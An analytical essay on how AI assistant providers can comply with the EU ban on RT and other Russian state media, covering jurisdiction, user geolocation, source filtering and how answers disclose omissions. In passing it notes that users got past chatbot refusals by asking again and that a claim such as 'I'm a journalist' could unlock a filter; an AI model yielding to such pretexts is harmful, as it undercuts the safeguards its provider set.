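Whether the Austrian injunction against Facebook applied worldwide is disputed. The Austrian Supreme Court published a summary of its 2020 decision under the title *Worldwide Obligation of Facebook to Cease and Desist*. Several legal scholars argue in Verfassungsblog's *No “Censor for the World”* (2020) that the injunction never applied outside Austria, because Glawischnig-Piesczek had never asked for that. Facebook had geoblocked the original comment in Austria, and in 2017 the Supreme Court had tacitly accepted this as compliance. The scholars seem to be right. They quote the court as leaving the worldwide question open, and despite the summary's title, the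 court reports in it only that an appeal court refused to limit the order to Austria and that Facebook did not raise the matter again.

The Austrian Supreme Court had drawn a more useful distinction a few months earlier, in a copyright case that Verfassungsblog also describes. It said that copyright claims stop at the border but rights protecting a person's reputation generally do not. This makes sense, since Glawischnig-Piesczek could lose a job abroad because of what an employer there read.

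A ban on RT looks more like the copyright case. Its main purpose is to protect public order in the EU, and a Kenyan reading RT in Nairobi does very little to disturb that. The Commission does maintain that the listed outlets disinform "global audiences", and shutting RT out of as many countries as possible would serve the ban's second purpose, putting pressure on Russia. But when the EU's foreign policy chief announced the ban in 2022, he spoke of stopping the two outlets "from broadcasting in the Union", as Cabrera Blázquez records. It would be odd to infer a much larger aim that nobody announced.

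### The Australian regulator and X

The best discussion of worldwide blocking comes from an Australian court case. On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon in Sydney, and an 11-second video of it spread online. The next day the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the video from 65 addresses on its platform. X agreed to geoblock the posts in Australia. The Commissioner said this was not enough because many Australians use VPNs and could still watch the video, and asked the court to make X hide the posts from everyone.

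In *Global content orders*, Svantesson (2024) calls this the problem of "scope of jurisdiction", meaning how much of the world a decision about content should cover, and describes Australia's record on it as mixed. In the X case, Justice Kennett granted a temporary worldwide order on 22 April, before X's lawyer had proper instructions, but refused to extend it on 13 May after hearing both sides.

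In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), the judge reasoned in two steps, and the first went against X. The Australian law defines removal as making material inaccessible to users "in Australia", and he took this to mean anyone physically there. A man in Sydney whose VPN makes him appear to be in Oslo is still in Australia, so geoblocking had not fully removed the video.

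But the law required only reasonable steps, and the judge held that worldwide blocking was not one of them. Blocking the video worldwide would have let an Australian official decide what people with no connection to Australia could see. He relied on the "comity of nations", the principle that states do not interfere in each other's affairs, and said that what X may show users in a country is ordinarily a matter for that country's government. Parliament could have overridden the principle, but only in clear words. He also doubted that the order would do much good, since people could find the video on other platforms and experts on both sides agreed that no American court would enforce the order.

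This ruling was preliminary and never became final. The Conversation's *Elon Musk says he won a battle for free speech in court* links to a report that the regulator dropped its court effort. The reasoning still applies well to assistants. A user in Berlin who hides her location with a VPN is still in the EU, and a provider can't say that the ban no longer applies to her. It can say that it took reasonable steps to find out where she was, and that removing RT worldwide to reach her would have been disproportionate.

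### What platforms did without an order

In the Australian case, unlike X, Meta and Reddit removed the video from their platforms altogether, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. The judge said X could readily have justified doing the same, but that Australia could not make it do so.

In 2012, Twitter (now X) began withholding posts country by country. Users in the country where a post was withheld saw a notice saying so, and everyone else saw the post. Twitter also sent many of the demands it received to a public database, so that outsiders could see who was asking for what. The first well-known use was against a neo-Nazi group's account in Germany. X blocked accounts in India the same way in 2025, except that the government would not let it publish the orders.

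YouTube imposed a regional block and then a global one within a fortnight. On 1 March 2022 it blocked the channels of RT and Sputnik across Europe. On 11 March it blocked channels linked to Russian state-funded media everywhere, citing its own rule against denying, minimising or trivialising well-documented violent events. The EU ban did not require the global block, so a viewer in Nairobi lost RT's channel because of YouTube's own decision.

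A provider can reasonably choose to remove an outlet worldwide, because this is simple to run, a VPN doesn't defeat it, and a company is entitled to its own standards. But the provider can't cite the law as its reason for removing the outlet for people the law doesn't cover. It has to defend that removal as an editorial judgement and explain why the same judgement doesn't apply to other state broadcasters that did something similar. It also gives up the main advantage of a government ban, which is that someone can challenge the ban in court.

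Applying local bans worldwide as a general practice would be far worse than one company's decision about RT. If every government's ban covered everyone, assistants could not use Novaya Gazeta to answer readers in Berlin because of Russia's orders, or Dawn to answer readers in Lahore because of India's. They could use only outlets that no government had banned. So by default, a ban should change answers only for people in the territory of the government that issued it.

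### How far the EU's own rule goes

That default suits most bans, but the EU's sanctions law goes further in one direction. Article 13 of Regulation 833/2014 contains the clause that the EU puts into all its sanctions regulations. Under it, the regulation applies:

- within the territory of the EU
- on aircraft and ships under a member state's jurisdiction
- to any national of a member state, inside or outside the EU
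- to any company or other body set up under a member state's law, inside or outside the EU
- to any company or other body in respect of business done wholly or partly within the EU

The regulation, as consolidated by the European Union (2025), defines its territory as the places where the EU treaty applies, "including their airspace". This includes a passenger using an assistant on a flight over Bavaria, but not users in Switzerland or Norway, whatever their own governments may require.

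The list describes who must obey the regulation, not whose reading it restricts. A Frenchwoman in Montreal breaks no rule by reading RT. The awkward case is a German engineer in San Francisco who maintains the search tool an American AI company uses to show RT to Americans. She is a national of a member state, and after *Ickeroth* an individual can be an operator, so the ban, read literally, might cover her work. A prosecutor seems unlikely to charge her, but a cautious employer could keep such staff away from decisions about listed outlets.

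In its email of March 2022, the European Commission told search engines to act only for "users located in the EU". It set no such limit in the passage on social media, which requires deleting posts and so removes them for everybody. An assistant answers one person at a time, as a search engine does, so the instruction to search engines is the closer model.

According to a June 2022 answer in the Commission's FAQ document *Media* (2026), an EU company may not sell satellite capacity for showing a listed channel abroad, even when no viewer is in the EU. The Commission cites Article 13, which binds the company wherever its customers are.

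By that reasoning, the ban applies to a European AI company anywhere in the world. The email, though, makes no exception for European search engines, so a company such as France's Qwant could have read it as permission to show RT to users in Brazil. Neither document binds a court, but the FAQ answer is the safer guide for a provider because it is later and based on the wording of Article 13, and because Article 2f is not limited to broadcasts received in the EU.

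### A French provider and an American one

The table applies these rules to two companies. "Settled" refers only to the territorial question, because no court has yet ruled that the ban covers assistants.

| | User in the EU | User outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| **French provider** | The ban applies. Settled: the company and the user are both in the EU. | The ban probably applies. Not settled: Article 13 and the FAQs point that way, the 2022 email points the other way, and no court has decided. |
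| **American provider** | The ban applies. Settled by the text: the company is doing business in the EU. | The ban does not apply to the company. Settled, unless an EU company or EU nationals help to provide the service. |

The law requires the American company to apply the ban to the user in Berlin, but enforcement is less certain. The Commission's email named Google as an example of a search engine that had to comply, so being American is no defence. A two-person company in Texas is bound as well, but it could probably ignore a German court for as long as it kept its staff and money out of Europe.

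The French company's position towards a user in Nairobi is the hardest of the four. If the Commission's answer on satellites applies and she asks the French assistant Vibe what RT reported today, the company has to withhold RT from her, while ChatGPT may give her a full summary. She loses little because she can switch, but the company loses a little business and has to explain to her why European sanctions affect a user in Kenya.

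Critics could fairly ask how Europeans would react if a Chinese company refused to tell a user in Berlin about Liu Xiaobo on the same ground, that its home country's law binds it everywhere. Part of the answer is that states do regulate what their own companies do abroad, for example through laws against bribing foreign officials. The Australian judge objected to a government controlling a *foreign* company's dealings with foreign users, whereas France would be controlling a French company. But the Kenyan reader hasn't consented to either government's choices, and the ban's main purpose gives little reason to include her.

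A French provider that follows the narrow rule would therefore like to limit the ban to users in the EU. Doing so without asking the authorities would be rash, because some member states punish breaches with prison. The provider could ask the French authorities for a written position, withhold listed outlets everywhere until they reply, and publish the answer. Moving users outside the EU to a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, might not solve the problem. Since 2024, Article 8a of the regulation has required EU companies to use their "best efforts" to stop foreign companies they control from undermining the sanctions.

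American providers can end up in the same position as a French provider without noticing. Many of them serve Europeans through a subsidiary, often in Ireland, and a company set up under Irish law is an EU company under Article 13. OpenAI's European terms of use, for example, have named OpenAI Ireland as the provider for users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which includes Norway and Iceland. On the Commission's reasoning, the ban would then apply to answers given to a user in Zurich, although Switzerland is not in the EU. The ban would not cover those answers if her contract were with the parent company in San Francisco and the Irish company had no part in running the service.

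Nobody seems to have tested whether an EU ban also covers users outside the EU when an Irish company serves them, and a provider's corporate structure is a strange basis for deciding what a Swiss reader may see. To check whether it has this problem, a provider can list which of its companies contracts with users in each country and which one runs the search tool. If an Irish company does either for people outside the EU, the provider should get legal advice before assuming that a filter for the 27 member states is enough.

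## Locating the user and filtering out banned sources

A provider that applies the EU ban only where the law requires it has to determine, before each answer, whether the user is in the EU and whether any page the answer draws on comes from a listed outlet. The provider can determine the first fairly well from information it already holds. The second is harder, because one RT article can appear at many web addresses.

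### Working out where the user is

To apply this ban, the provider needs to know only whether a user is in the EU, not her street or even her country, so the most intrusive ways of locating her are hard to justify.

The best starting point is the user's internet address, which reaches the provider with every request. Commercial databases match blocks of these addresses to places. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four of these databases against 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country less than 1% of the time. They were much less accurate about the exact location, especially on mobile networks, where the median error was about 180 to 210 km, compared with 3 to 16 km on fixed lines. But a phone that appears 200 km from its owner is usually still in the right country. Many of the European mistakes confused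 neighbours such as Germany and France, which makes no difference to a ban that covers both, though confusing Germany with Switzerland would matter if the ban covered only Germany.

The true error rate is probably higher, because many real users have VPNs or shared connections, which Nabi and colleagues tried to exclude by leaving out addresses that appeared in more than one place.

Marques and Gasser (2026) tested the same four companies' databases by timing signals in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*. A signal can't travel faster than light does in a fibre-optic cable, so a short delay between an address and a device in a known place proves that the address is nearby. On 30 June 2026, the databases' country estimates were compatible with the delays for 94% to 99% of addresses in the older IPv4 format, but for only 81% to 89% in the newer IPv6 format. Both researchers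 work for IPinfo, one of the four companies, and its database came first in both formats. Their sample also included routers and the servers of popular websites, so these aren't error rates for people at home. The results do suggest that a provider should be less sure of a user's country when it estimates it from an IPv6 address.

*Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) examined IP addresses with suspicious signal times and found that databases had wrongly placed a number of them in the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Such errors may filter sources for people outside the EU more often than they fail to filter them for people inside it.

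An internet address gives the wrong country when someone's traffic joins the internet in another country. VPNs route traffic this way on purpose. An American in Berlin who is roaming on her home phone contract usually appears to be in the United States, because her operator sends her data through its own network. An employee in Frankfurt may appear to be in Chicago if the company's network connects to the internet there.

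A paid account also has a billing country, which is fairly hard to fake and requires no extra personal data, since the provider already needs it to charge the user. But it only shows where she pays from, so relying on it alone would put some travellers in the wrong country. Free users don't have a billing country, and a company account billed in Dublin may cover staff on three continents.

*Regulation (EU) 2017/1128* (2017) lets people who subscribe to online content services such as film streaming keep using them during a temporary stay in another EU member state, so the services have to check where their subscribers live. They may use no more than two kinds of evidence, and the law firm Wolf Theiss lists an identity card, bank details, a billing address and an IP address among the options. The regulation concerns where people live, while the ban on RT depends on where they are at the moment,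 but the limit suggests that EU lawmakers consider two ordinary pieces of evidence enough to establish someone's country.

Device settings add little, because Berlin shares its time zone with Zurich and Oslo, and people seldom change their phone's region when they travel. Satellite positioning would settle nearly every case, but it needs the user's permission and creates a record of exactly where she was when she asked about a banned outlet. TechRadar's *Australia expects platforms to "stop under-16s from using VPNs"* predicts that social media companies will compare internet addresses with satellite positions and past addresses to spot VPN users. That might be proportionate for protecting children, but it seems excessive when the worst result of a mistake is that an adult reads RT. Strict rules can also push people towards VPNs. According to TechRadar, sign-ups with some VPN companies rose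 by 1,400% after the UK's Online Safety Act.

Asking users where they are intrudes least on their privacy, but anyone who wants RT can lie, as Cerf objected in the Yahoo case. Users' answers are more useful for correcting mistakes. If a database places a woman in Basel on the German side of the border, she should be able to correct it, and the provider could believe her if her billing country is also Switzerland.

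Language is a poor guide to a user's location, although it is already available to the model. Most speakers of Spanish, Portuguese and French live outside the EU. A filter that switched on for French would block RT for readers in Dakar and Montreal but not for a user in Berlin who writes in English. A filter that switched on for Russian would treat a Russian-speaking Latvian differently from her Latvian-speaking neighbour, although the same ban covers both. Language also doesn't show which answers are likely to need filtering. In ISD's chatbot audit, Maristany de las Casas found roughly similar sources in all five languages.

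### Requests through other companies' software

Many questions reach a model through another company's product, such as a travel app or a bank's help page. The request comes from that company's server, so the model's maker never sees the user's internet address. OpenAI's *Web search* and Anthropic's *Web search tool*, both guides for developers, describe a field for the user's approximate location. This field is meant to improve local results, such as nearby restaurants, and the developer fills it in. The developer can also leave it empty or enter London for everyone.

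The model's maker could require developers who serve the public to send the user's country code, and apply the ban whenever an EU-based developer sends none. Developers have a reason to cooperate, since they may well be operators under the ban themselves.

In its own app, a provider can sensibly locate users by internet address, using the billing country instead if the address belongs to a known VPN or data centre. It can record only whether the user is in the EU and discard the rest. No court has decided whether this would be enough for the ban on RT, though it would probably meet the standard in Google's right-to-be-forgotten case. If a free user is on a VPN, the provider has no billing country to use and has to guess.

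### How many answers location errors affect

To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose an assistant gives 10 million answers a day, 30% of them to users in the EU. Suppose also that, without a filter, 0.2% of answers everywhere would draw on a listed outlet, and that the provider wrongly places 2% of EU users outside the EU and 2% of other users inside it. That error rate is higher than the one Nabi and colleagues measured, to allow for VPNs.

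- **Inside the EU:** 3 million answers × 0.2% = 6,000 that the provider should filter. It misses 2% of them, or 120.
- **Outside the EU:** 7 million answers × 0.2% = 14,000 that it should leave alone. It filters 2% of them, or 280.

The second number is larger only because more users live outside the EU. Together the errors affect 400 answers a day, or one in 25,000.

The provider can miss fewer EU users by treating doubtful cases as European, but it will then filter answers for more people outside the EU. Suppose this cuts the share of EU users it misplaces to 0.5% but raises the share of other users it misplaces to 6%. Each day it would fail to filter 30 answers that it should, which is 90 fewer possible breaches of the law. But it would needlessly filter 840 answers, and 560 more people would lose a source that is legal where they live. That seems a bad trade, particularly since American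 regulators have complained about companies that apply foreign speech rules to Americans.

The example assumes that misplaced users want RT no more than other users do, but people who hide their location may want it more. If 1% of the answers to misplaced EU users drew on a listed outlet, rather than 0.2%, the provider would miss 600 such answers a day instead of 120. But most of those users would have gone to some trouble to get RT and could probably find it without an assistant.

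### Four places to put the filter

Once the provider knows that the ban applies, it can remove listed outlets at four points.

| Where | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | Can it differ by country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Passages the model might recite, and some of the outlet's slant | Anything published later, and copies on other sites | High: a new training run | Only with a separate model |
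| **Retrieval** | Pages at listed addresses, before the model reads them | Unknown mirror sites, reposts, and what the model remembers | Low, apart from keeping the list up to date | Yes |
| **Standing instruction** | Some pages that credit a listed outlet | Whatever the model overlooks or a user talks it into | Very low | Yes |
| **Check on the finished answer** | Links to listed addresses and long copied passages | Most paraphrases and translations | Some delay and computing | Yes |

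Assistants should filter out banned sources mainly at retrieval, because this takes little effort and can be switched on for one user and off for the next. It is also a standard feature. OpenAI lets developers block up to 100 domains in a web search. The 2025 version of Anthropic's guide describes a similar list that a customer can set for its whole organisation, and individual requests can tighten that list but not loosen it. Both companies' lists cover subdomains automatically. Customers set these lists, but the two companies can presumably apply longer ones of their own.

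The filter has to cover every way the assistant can get a page. OpenAI's models can open pages as well as search for them, so a filter on search results alone would not stop a model from opening an RT link that a user pasted in. OpenAI also offers a mode that uses stored pages instead of the live web, and the ban covers stored copies of RT articles too.

A provider can't rely on the blocks that internet companies apply to their customers in the EU. Most of these blocks disrupt the step in which a customer's device looks up a website's numerical address, but assistants usually fetch pages from data centres, which may use other look-up services. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Resing and colleagues, 2024) reports fairly little blocking in 2023 tests of access from data centres.

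Filters can also let blocked sources through. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported finding blocked domains among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. Another member couldn't reproduce the problem, and the developer didn't see it again in two or three later runs. It may have been a temporary fault or a mistake in the developer's test setup.

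The developer could look for the blocked domains because OpenAI supplies a complete list of the pages a model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. A provider can use the same list to make the final check much stronger. If a banned address appears there, the software can discard the draft and run the question again without that page. This catches an answer that paraphrases RT without linking to it, which a check on the wording alone would usually miss. The user waits longer, but only for the few answers that fail. The check has to ignore text the user pastes in, or a teacher who wants help analysing an RT article will get no answer.

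A standing instruction is worth adding for pages that the list misses, such as one that credits RT in its last line. It shouldn't be the main defence, because users can sometimes get past a refusal by asking again, as RSF's testers did.

Removing listed outlets from the training data, as Tilde did, costs the most and doesn't filter out their new articles. Most providers can leave their training data alone, since the ban mostly doesn't cover what a model has learned from it, and the final check can catch long passages repeated from it. Training the model to avoid listed outlets is even riskier, because it can change the model's other answers.

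### A fixed list or the model's judgement

A provider could give the model the text of the ban and let it decide which pages it may use, instead of keeping a list of banned sites. Because the model reads every page, it may detect that an unfamiliar website is reprinting RT before anybody has added the site to a list.

Legal judgement is a bad task to give a model. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of RT is content by RT, and a model's answer would probably change with the wording of the question, so the provider couldn't tell a regulator or a user what its rule was. A model's training data may also predate changes to the list of banned outlets, such as the eight that the EU added in 2025. And the model might judge pages by their opinions. A model that has learned what Russian propaganda sounds like could reject a Ukrainian newspaper's criticism of conscription, and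 the provider would then be applying a content ban that no EU institution has adopted.

Staff can inspect a fixed list, lawyers can defend each entry, and the list gives the same result every time, but it contains only the addresses someone has found.

It works best for people to decide which outlets and websites the ban covers, and for the model to check only whether an unlisted page reproduces an article from a listed outlet. Staff can compare the model's answer with the original article. Since some of the chatbots in ISD's audit had difficulty recognising reposted state material, the provider should also have software that compares new pages with stored copies of the outlets' recent articles. Storing the articles for this purpose probably doesn't breach Article 2f, because it doesn't transmit them to an audience.

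### Why the list is never complete

The EU names the banned outlets but doesn't give their web addresses, so everyone who applies the ban has to work out the addresses, and their lists vary widely. In May 2022 the German academic computing centre GWDG blocked nine addresses (*DNS blocking related to EU-VO 2022/350*, 2022). ISD collected 58 for its 2025 audit of internet providers and called on the Commission to publish and update an official list. Van der Sar reports that the Dutch providers' trade association arrived at 796. The EU banned more outlets after May 2022, but the compilers also disagreed widely about what to include. A list of 796 also far exceeds the 100 entries that OpenAI allows a developer.

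Regulators disagree about which addresses to block, so copying one regulator's list doesn't solve the problem. In *Media*, the Commission refers companies to lists from only four countries: Lithuania, Austria, Estonia and Denmark. It also tells them to block a banned domain together with all its subdomains. Kristoff and colleagues found that German providers blocked only a subdomain of one RT mirror site, while Austrian providers blocked only its main address. Austrian providers also blocked mirrors of RT's Spanish site that were still available in Spain.

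New addresses keep appearing. In an earlier investigation, ISD found 20 domains and 11 subdomains for German audiences in RT's own infrastructure. RT had registered the first of these within days of the ban and more than half in the year before the investigation. Mirrors aren't always blocked once they are found. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* reported that one RT mirror from March 2022 was still available throughout the EU.

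The material also moves to places that a provider can't sensibly block. GMF's *Catch Me If EU Can* examined every link that RT's and Sputnik's official accounts on X and Telegram posted in seven languages in 2024, and found 308 that led to mirror sites, duplicate accounts or podcasts. Some of the podcasts are on Apple's and Spotify's platforms, and not all of them mention Sputnik in their descriptions. A provider wouldn't block all of Spotify because of a few Sputnik series, so it has to block the individual shows.

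Independent websites that repost an article are harder to anticipate. ChatGPT took an English RT article from an Azerbaijani website and cited it in reply to questions in Italian, Spanish and German. A complete list of RT's addresses and mirrors would not have stopped this, and neither would a filter based on language. Comparing the page with RT's recent articles might not have worked either, because the article may have been years old, so the comparison needs stored copies that go back a long way. The right response is usually to block only the reposted page, unless the site reposts RT all the time.

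Tigerweb, a company in Crimea, runs the Pravda network, a group of more than 150 websites that constantly repost material for readers in many countries. DFRLab found that the network automatically republishes Russian media and Telegram channels in more than 80 languages. Software that looks for identical sentences will miss a Lenta article translated into Portuguese, so the software has to compare meaning across languages. That makes false matches more likely, since two independent reports of the same event can also resemble each other.

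The network mixes banned and unbanned material. Its five largest sources in March 2026 included RT, RIA Novosti and Lenta, which the EU has listed, and the news agency TASS, which it hasn't. In February 2026, twenty of the sites carried a story about a phone call in which Ukraine's president supposedly told the Belgian prime minister that the front was collapsing. DFRLab found no evidence of the call. The sites attributed the story to a local Belgian radio station, so a filter for listed outlets would not have removed it.

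A provider may still have legal grounds to drop the whole network. The EU sanctioned Tigerweb in 2025 for running it. If those sanctions freeze the company's assets, as EU sanctions on companies normally do, the Commission's argument that content is an economic resource would cover everything on Tigerweb's sites, including the TASS articles. The argument wouldn't cover the same articles on TASS's own website.

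### Lawful sites that get caught

A longer list blocks more banned material, but it also blocks more material that the ban doesn't cover. Kristoff and colleagues documented that some internet providers in Germany kept blocking two websites after the operators had removed the sanctioned content and the regulator had taken both sites off its list. It took a few months before customers of every provider could reach the sites again.

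Other cases are less clear-cut because a site carries both banned and permitted channels. In December 2024 Lithuania's media regulator asked Google to remove more than 620 websites from its search results because they gave access to banned Russian channels. Google removed 201, according to TechNadu's *EU Sanctions Prompt Google to Deindex Over 200 Websites*. Many of these sites offered films and television without a licence, but one was a television portal that carried the BBC, CNN and Bloomberg alongside Russian and Ukrainian channels. Removing it also affected people who used it for the BBC. The Commission forbids EU companies to sell a package of channels if even one of them is on the list. An assistant can be more precise because it reads single pages. Anthropic's filter, for instance, can block one section of a website and leave the rest available.

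An AI company should be most wary of copying the Dutch list, which includes Weibo and ShareChat. The trade association advised its members to use the list, although it had not vetted any of the entries and acknowledged that some might be wrong.

Mistakes like that can easily outnumber the location errors in the invented example. If an overlong list removes a lawful source from one EU answer in a thousand, it affects about 3,000 answers a day, compared with 400 for all the location errors together. The provider correctly locates the users behind 5,880 of the 6,000 EU answers that need filtering. If the list is too short and the filter misses a tenth of those, that adds 588 missed answers to the 120 caused by location errors. A provider with limited time should therefore improve the list before collecting more location data.

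At ten minutes per entry, vetting the 796 Dutch entries would take one person only about 133 hours, or less than four working weeks. For every entry, the provider should record which listed outlet it belongs to, what the evidence is, who checked it and when. Website owners need a way to object, and someone should recheck each entry every few months, because sites change hands and some, as in the German case, remove the banned material.

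## Deciding what to tell the user

Once a filter has removed RT's pages, the assistant still has to answer the user in Berlin, who asked for RT by name and may not know that a ban exists. EU law limits what the provider may distribute to her but doesn't prescribe what to put in its place. The provider can choose among six kinds of answer, listed here from the most to the least restrictive:

1. Refusal: the assistant declines to answer.
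2. Silent omission: it answers from other sources and doesn't mention that it left any out.
3. Disclosed omission: it leaves the outlet out and tells the user that and why.
4. Description from permitted reporting: it explains what the outlet claims, using what other news organisations have written about it.
5. Labelled citation: it uses the outlet's own pages, links to them and states who controls the outlet.
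6. Unlabelled citation: it uses and links to those pages as it would any others.

For a listed outlet in the EU, the ban rules out both kinds of citation, except perhaps for short extracts in objective reporting.

### From refusal to citation

Refusal is the easiest answer to build and carries the least legal risk, but it also withholds much of what the ban allows, such as who runs RT and what Reuters has written about its coverage. OpenAI (2025) addresses a similar situation in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. OpenAI recommends that the model decline to help with the forgery but offer to help with the claim, and it counts a bare refusal as a violation. The case for offering such help is even stronger for the user in Berlin, because she hasn't asked for help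 with anything dishonest.

If an assistant refuses, any reason it gives should at least be true. ISD's analysts sometimes received a message from Gemini about unsafe topics, which would leave the user thinking something was wrong with her question.

Leaving out banned sources without saying so misleads users, who assume that the assistant chose its sources because they were relevant and reliable. They can't tell from the answer that a law made part of the choice. Silent omission does make for the smoothest answer, and it has a respectable defence, since an assistant that reads ten pages has passed over thousands and nobody expects a note about each of them. But another example in the 2025 Spec supports telling the user. A developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. OpenAI wants the model to mention that it can't answer in miles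 and then give the distance in kilometres, and it counts a reply in kilometres without that explanation as misleading. Answering a question about RT from Reuters without mentioning the ban is much the same mistake, and more is at stake.

Silence also hides the provider's errors. If the provider wrongly concludes that a user is in the EU, she can correct the mistake only if she knows that the assistant is withholding something.

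An assistant can avoid these problems by saying, in a sentence or two, that it has left something out. But if it does nothing more, the user in Berlin learns only why she has no answer.

An assistant can use permitted reporting to describe RT's coverage to the user, but that description has its own bias. News agencies probably write about RT mainly when it has published something outrageous or false, so an assistant that relies on their reports may make RT's daily output seem wilder than it is. The description can also be a day late.

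A labelled citation lets the user check the assistant's summary against the original. Where the law allows it, it is the best answer for someone who asked for RT by name. Some readers will ignore the label, or forget it by the time they repeat the claim. The provider also has to label every government's media by the same standard, or the label becomes a political statement.

People who want the provider to make no judgement at all may prefer an unlabelled citation. This works tolerably for RT, whose name many readers recognise, but badly for a site like VT Foreign Policy, whose connections hardly anyone would guess from its name. DeepSeek cited the site in ISD's audit. Maristany de las Casas reports that the site, formerly Veterans Today, has connections to the Strategic Culture Foundation, an outlet linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

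For an outlet listed in the EU, the best lawful answer gives a description based on other organisations' reporting and tells the user what is missing.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI has made a fairly detailed public promise about such notices. In early 2026 it was exploring adapted versions of its products with governments, through its OpenAI for Countries initiative, and piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. Its statement *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) explains what this "localization" may and may not change.

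Some limits apply everywhere. OpenAI won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, and it won't allow anyone to use them for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic life. It also commits itself to protecting users' privacy. For ChatGPT and other products that it offers directly to consumers, it makes further commitments:

- People should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.
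- Localization will not override the Spec's binding rules, including the one on objectivity. It may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".
- If the law requires an omission, each response affected will show the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content itself.
- ChatGPT will also identify any information it has added.

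Under the rule on omissions, the answer itself would include a note that ChatGPT had left out a Russian state outlet because of EU sanctions, so the user in Berlin wouldn't have to find this out from a policy document.

The rule on facts is harder to keep. If RT is the only source in the search results for a fact, leaving RT out changes the facts in the answer, with or without a notice. OpenAI can usually find the same facts elsewhere, but that doesn't help under a law like Russia's, which forbids people to report the facts themselves. The October 2025 Spec made an exception to the limits on localization for "legal compliance", while the February statement has no such exception. If OpenAI meant to drop it, the company would have to stay out of any country whose law required it to distort the facts. But the same statement allows omissions required by law, so it may just be a loose summary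 of the Spec.

Some governments may also forbid the notice. A confidential blocking order in India, for example, might force OpenAI to break either the law or its promise. A general notice that some sources may be unavailable in India for legal reasons might be lawful, but users still wouldn't know what was missing from a particular answer.

The promise covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to. A bank's help page running on the same model could therefore leave out sources without telling the user.

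OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a reorganisation around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency among them, and reports that models should still approach questions objectively by default. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the "red-line principles", OpenAI's most basic commitments, unchanged. In 2025 these included a general promise of transparency when OpenAI significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws, so that promise has probably survived.

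The rule about a notice in each response is less certain to have survived, because in 2025 it was in a separate section on complying with the law. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" when it explains what its highest-level rules are meant to prevent. This makes ChatGPT more likely to obey a ban, but does not affect whether it will tell the user that it has left something out.

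None of these documents is evidence of how ChatGPT behaves today. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, describes the Spec as partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current models. ChatGPT complied with requests for news from the banned outlets in RSF's tests that summer, so it had no omission to disclose. Users can still hold OpenAI to its promise if ChatGPT starts leaving RT out without telling them.

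### What to look for from other providers

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character and virtue. But the January 2026 version of the constitution does contain one relevant rule, that Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. A business that builds on Claude can't override this rule. The rule works well for refusals, but it doesn't clearly cover an answer that leaves out one source among ten, and it doesn't require Claude to give a reason. The user in Berlin could therefore learn less than under OpenAI's promise.

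Users learn less from an assistant's behaviour than from a published policy. Meta AI refused RSF's requests for news from the banned outlets, but a user can't tell from a refusal whether Meta has a rule about local law or how it would treat a ban in another country. A useful comparison of Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral with OpenAI would cover whether each company promises to mark omissions inside the answer and give the reason, whether that promise extends to products other companies build on its models, and what the company does when a government forbids the notice.

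### One question from three readers

Suppose three people ask an American company's assistant, "What is RT saying about the peace talks?" The subject is realistic because, in ISD's audit, questions about peace talks led to twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees. In the sample answers below, square brackets stand for the day's facts and links.

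A reader in Berlin could get this:

> According to [news agency], RT reported on [date] that [claim]. Ukraine's government disputes this and says that [its account]. The Russian state controls RT. The Kremlin's statement on the talks is at [link]. This answer doesn't use RT's own pages because EU sanctions forbid distributing them in the EU. If you are outside the EU, you can correct your location in the settings.

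A reader in Toronto could get this:

> In its main story on the talks today, RT claims that [claim] ([link to RT]). In a second article, RT argues that [argument] ([link to RT]). The Russian state controls RT. [News agency] reports that [its findings], and Ukraine's government says that [its account].

The third reader is a journalist in Paris, who adds that she is writing about how Russian media cover the talks:

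> [News agency] and [research group] both report that RT's coverage of the talks presents [one side] as [description] and seldom mentions [subject]. The Russian state controls RT. Ukraine's government says that [its account]. This answer relies on others' reports because EU sanctions forbid distributing RT's own pages in the EU. If you already have the RT articles you are writing about, you can paste their text here for translation or comparison with other accounts.

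The Toronto answer has no notice because the assistant hasn't left anything out. The EU ban doesn't cover that reader as long as no EU company or national helps provide the service. Canada's broadcasting regulator stopped television companies from carrying RT in 2022. That doesn't prevent an assistant from linking to RT's website, but the provider would also have to check Canada's sanctions. If a French company offered the assistant, it would probably have to give the Toronto reader something like the Berlin answer.

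The journalist gets a different answer from the reader in Berlin because she asked for something different. Her profession shouldn't matter, partly because the assistant has no way to verify it. The most loaded prompts in ISD's audit, which demanded sources for a fixed opinion, all began with "I'm a journalist". If those words unlocked RT, anyone could bypass the filter by typing them. A reader in Berlin who asked for an analysis of RT's coverage should get the same help as the journalist.

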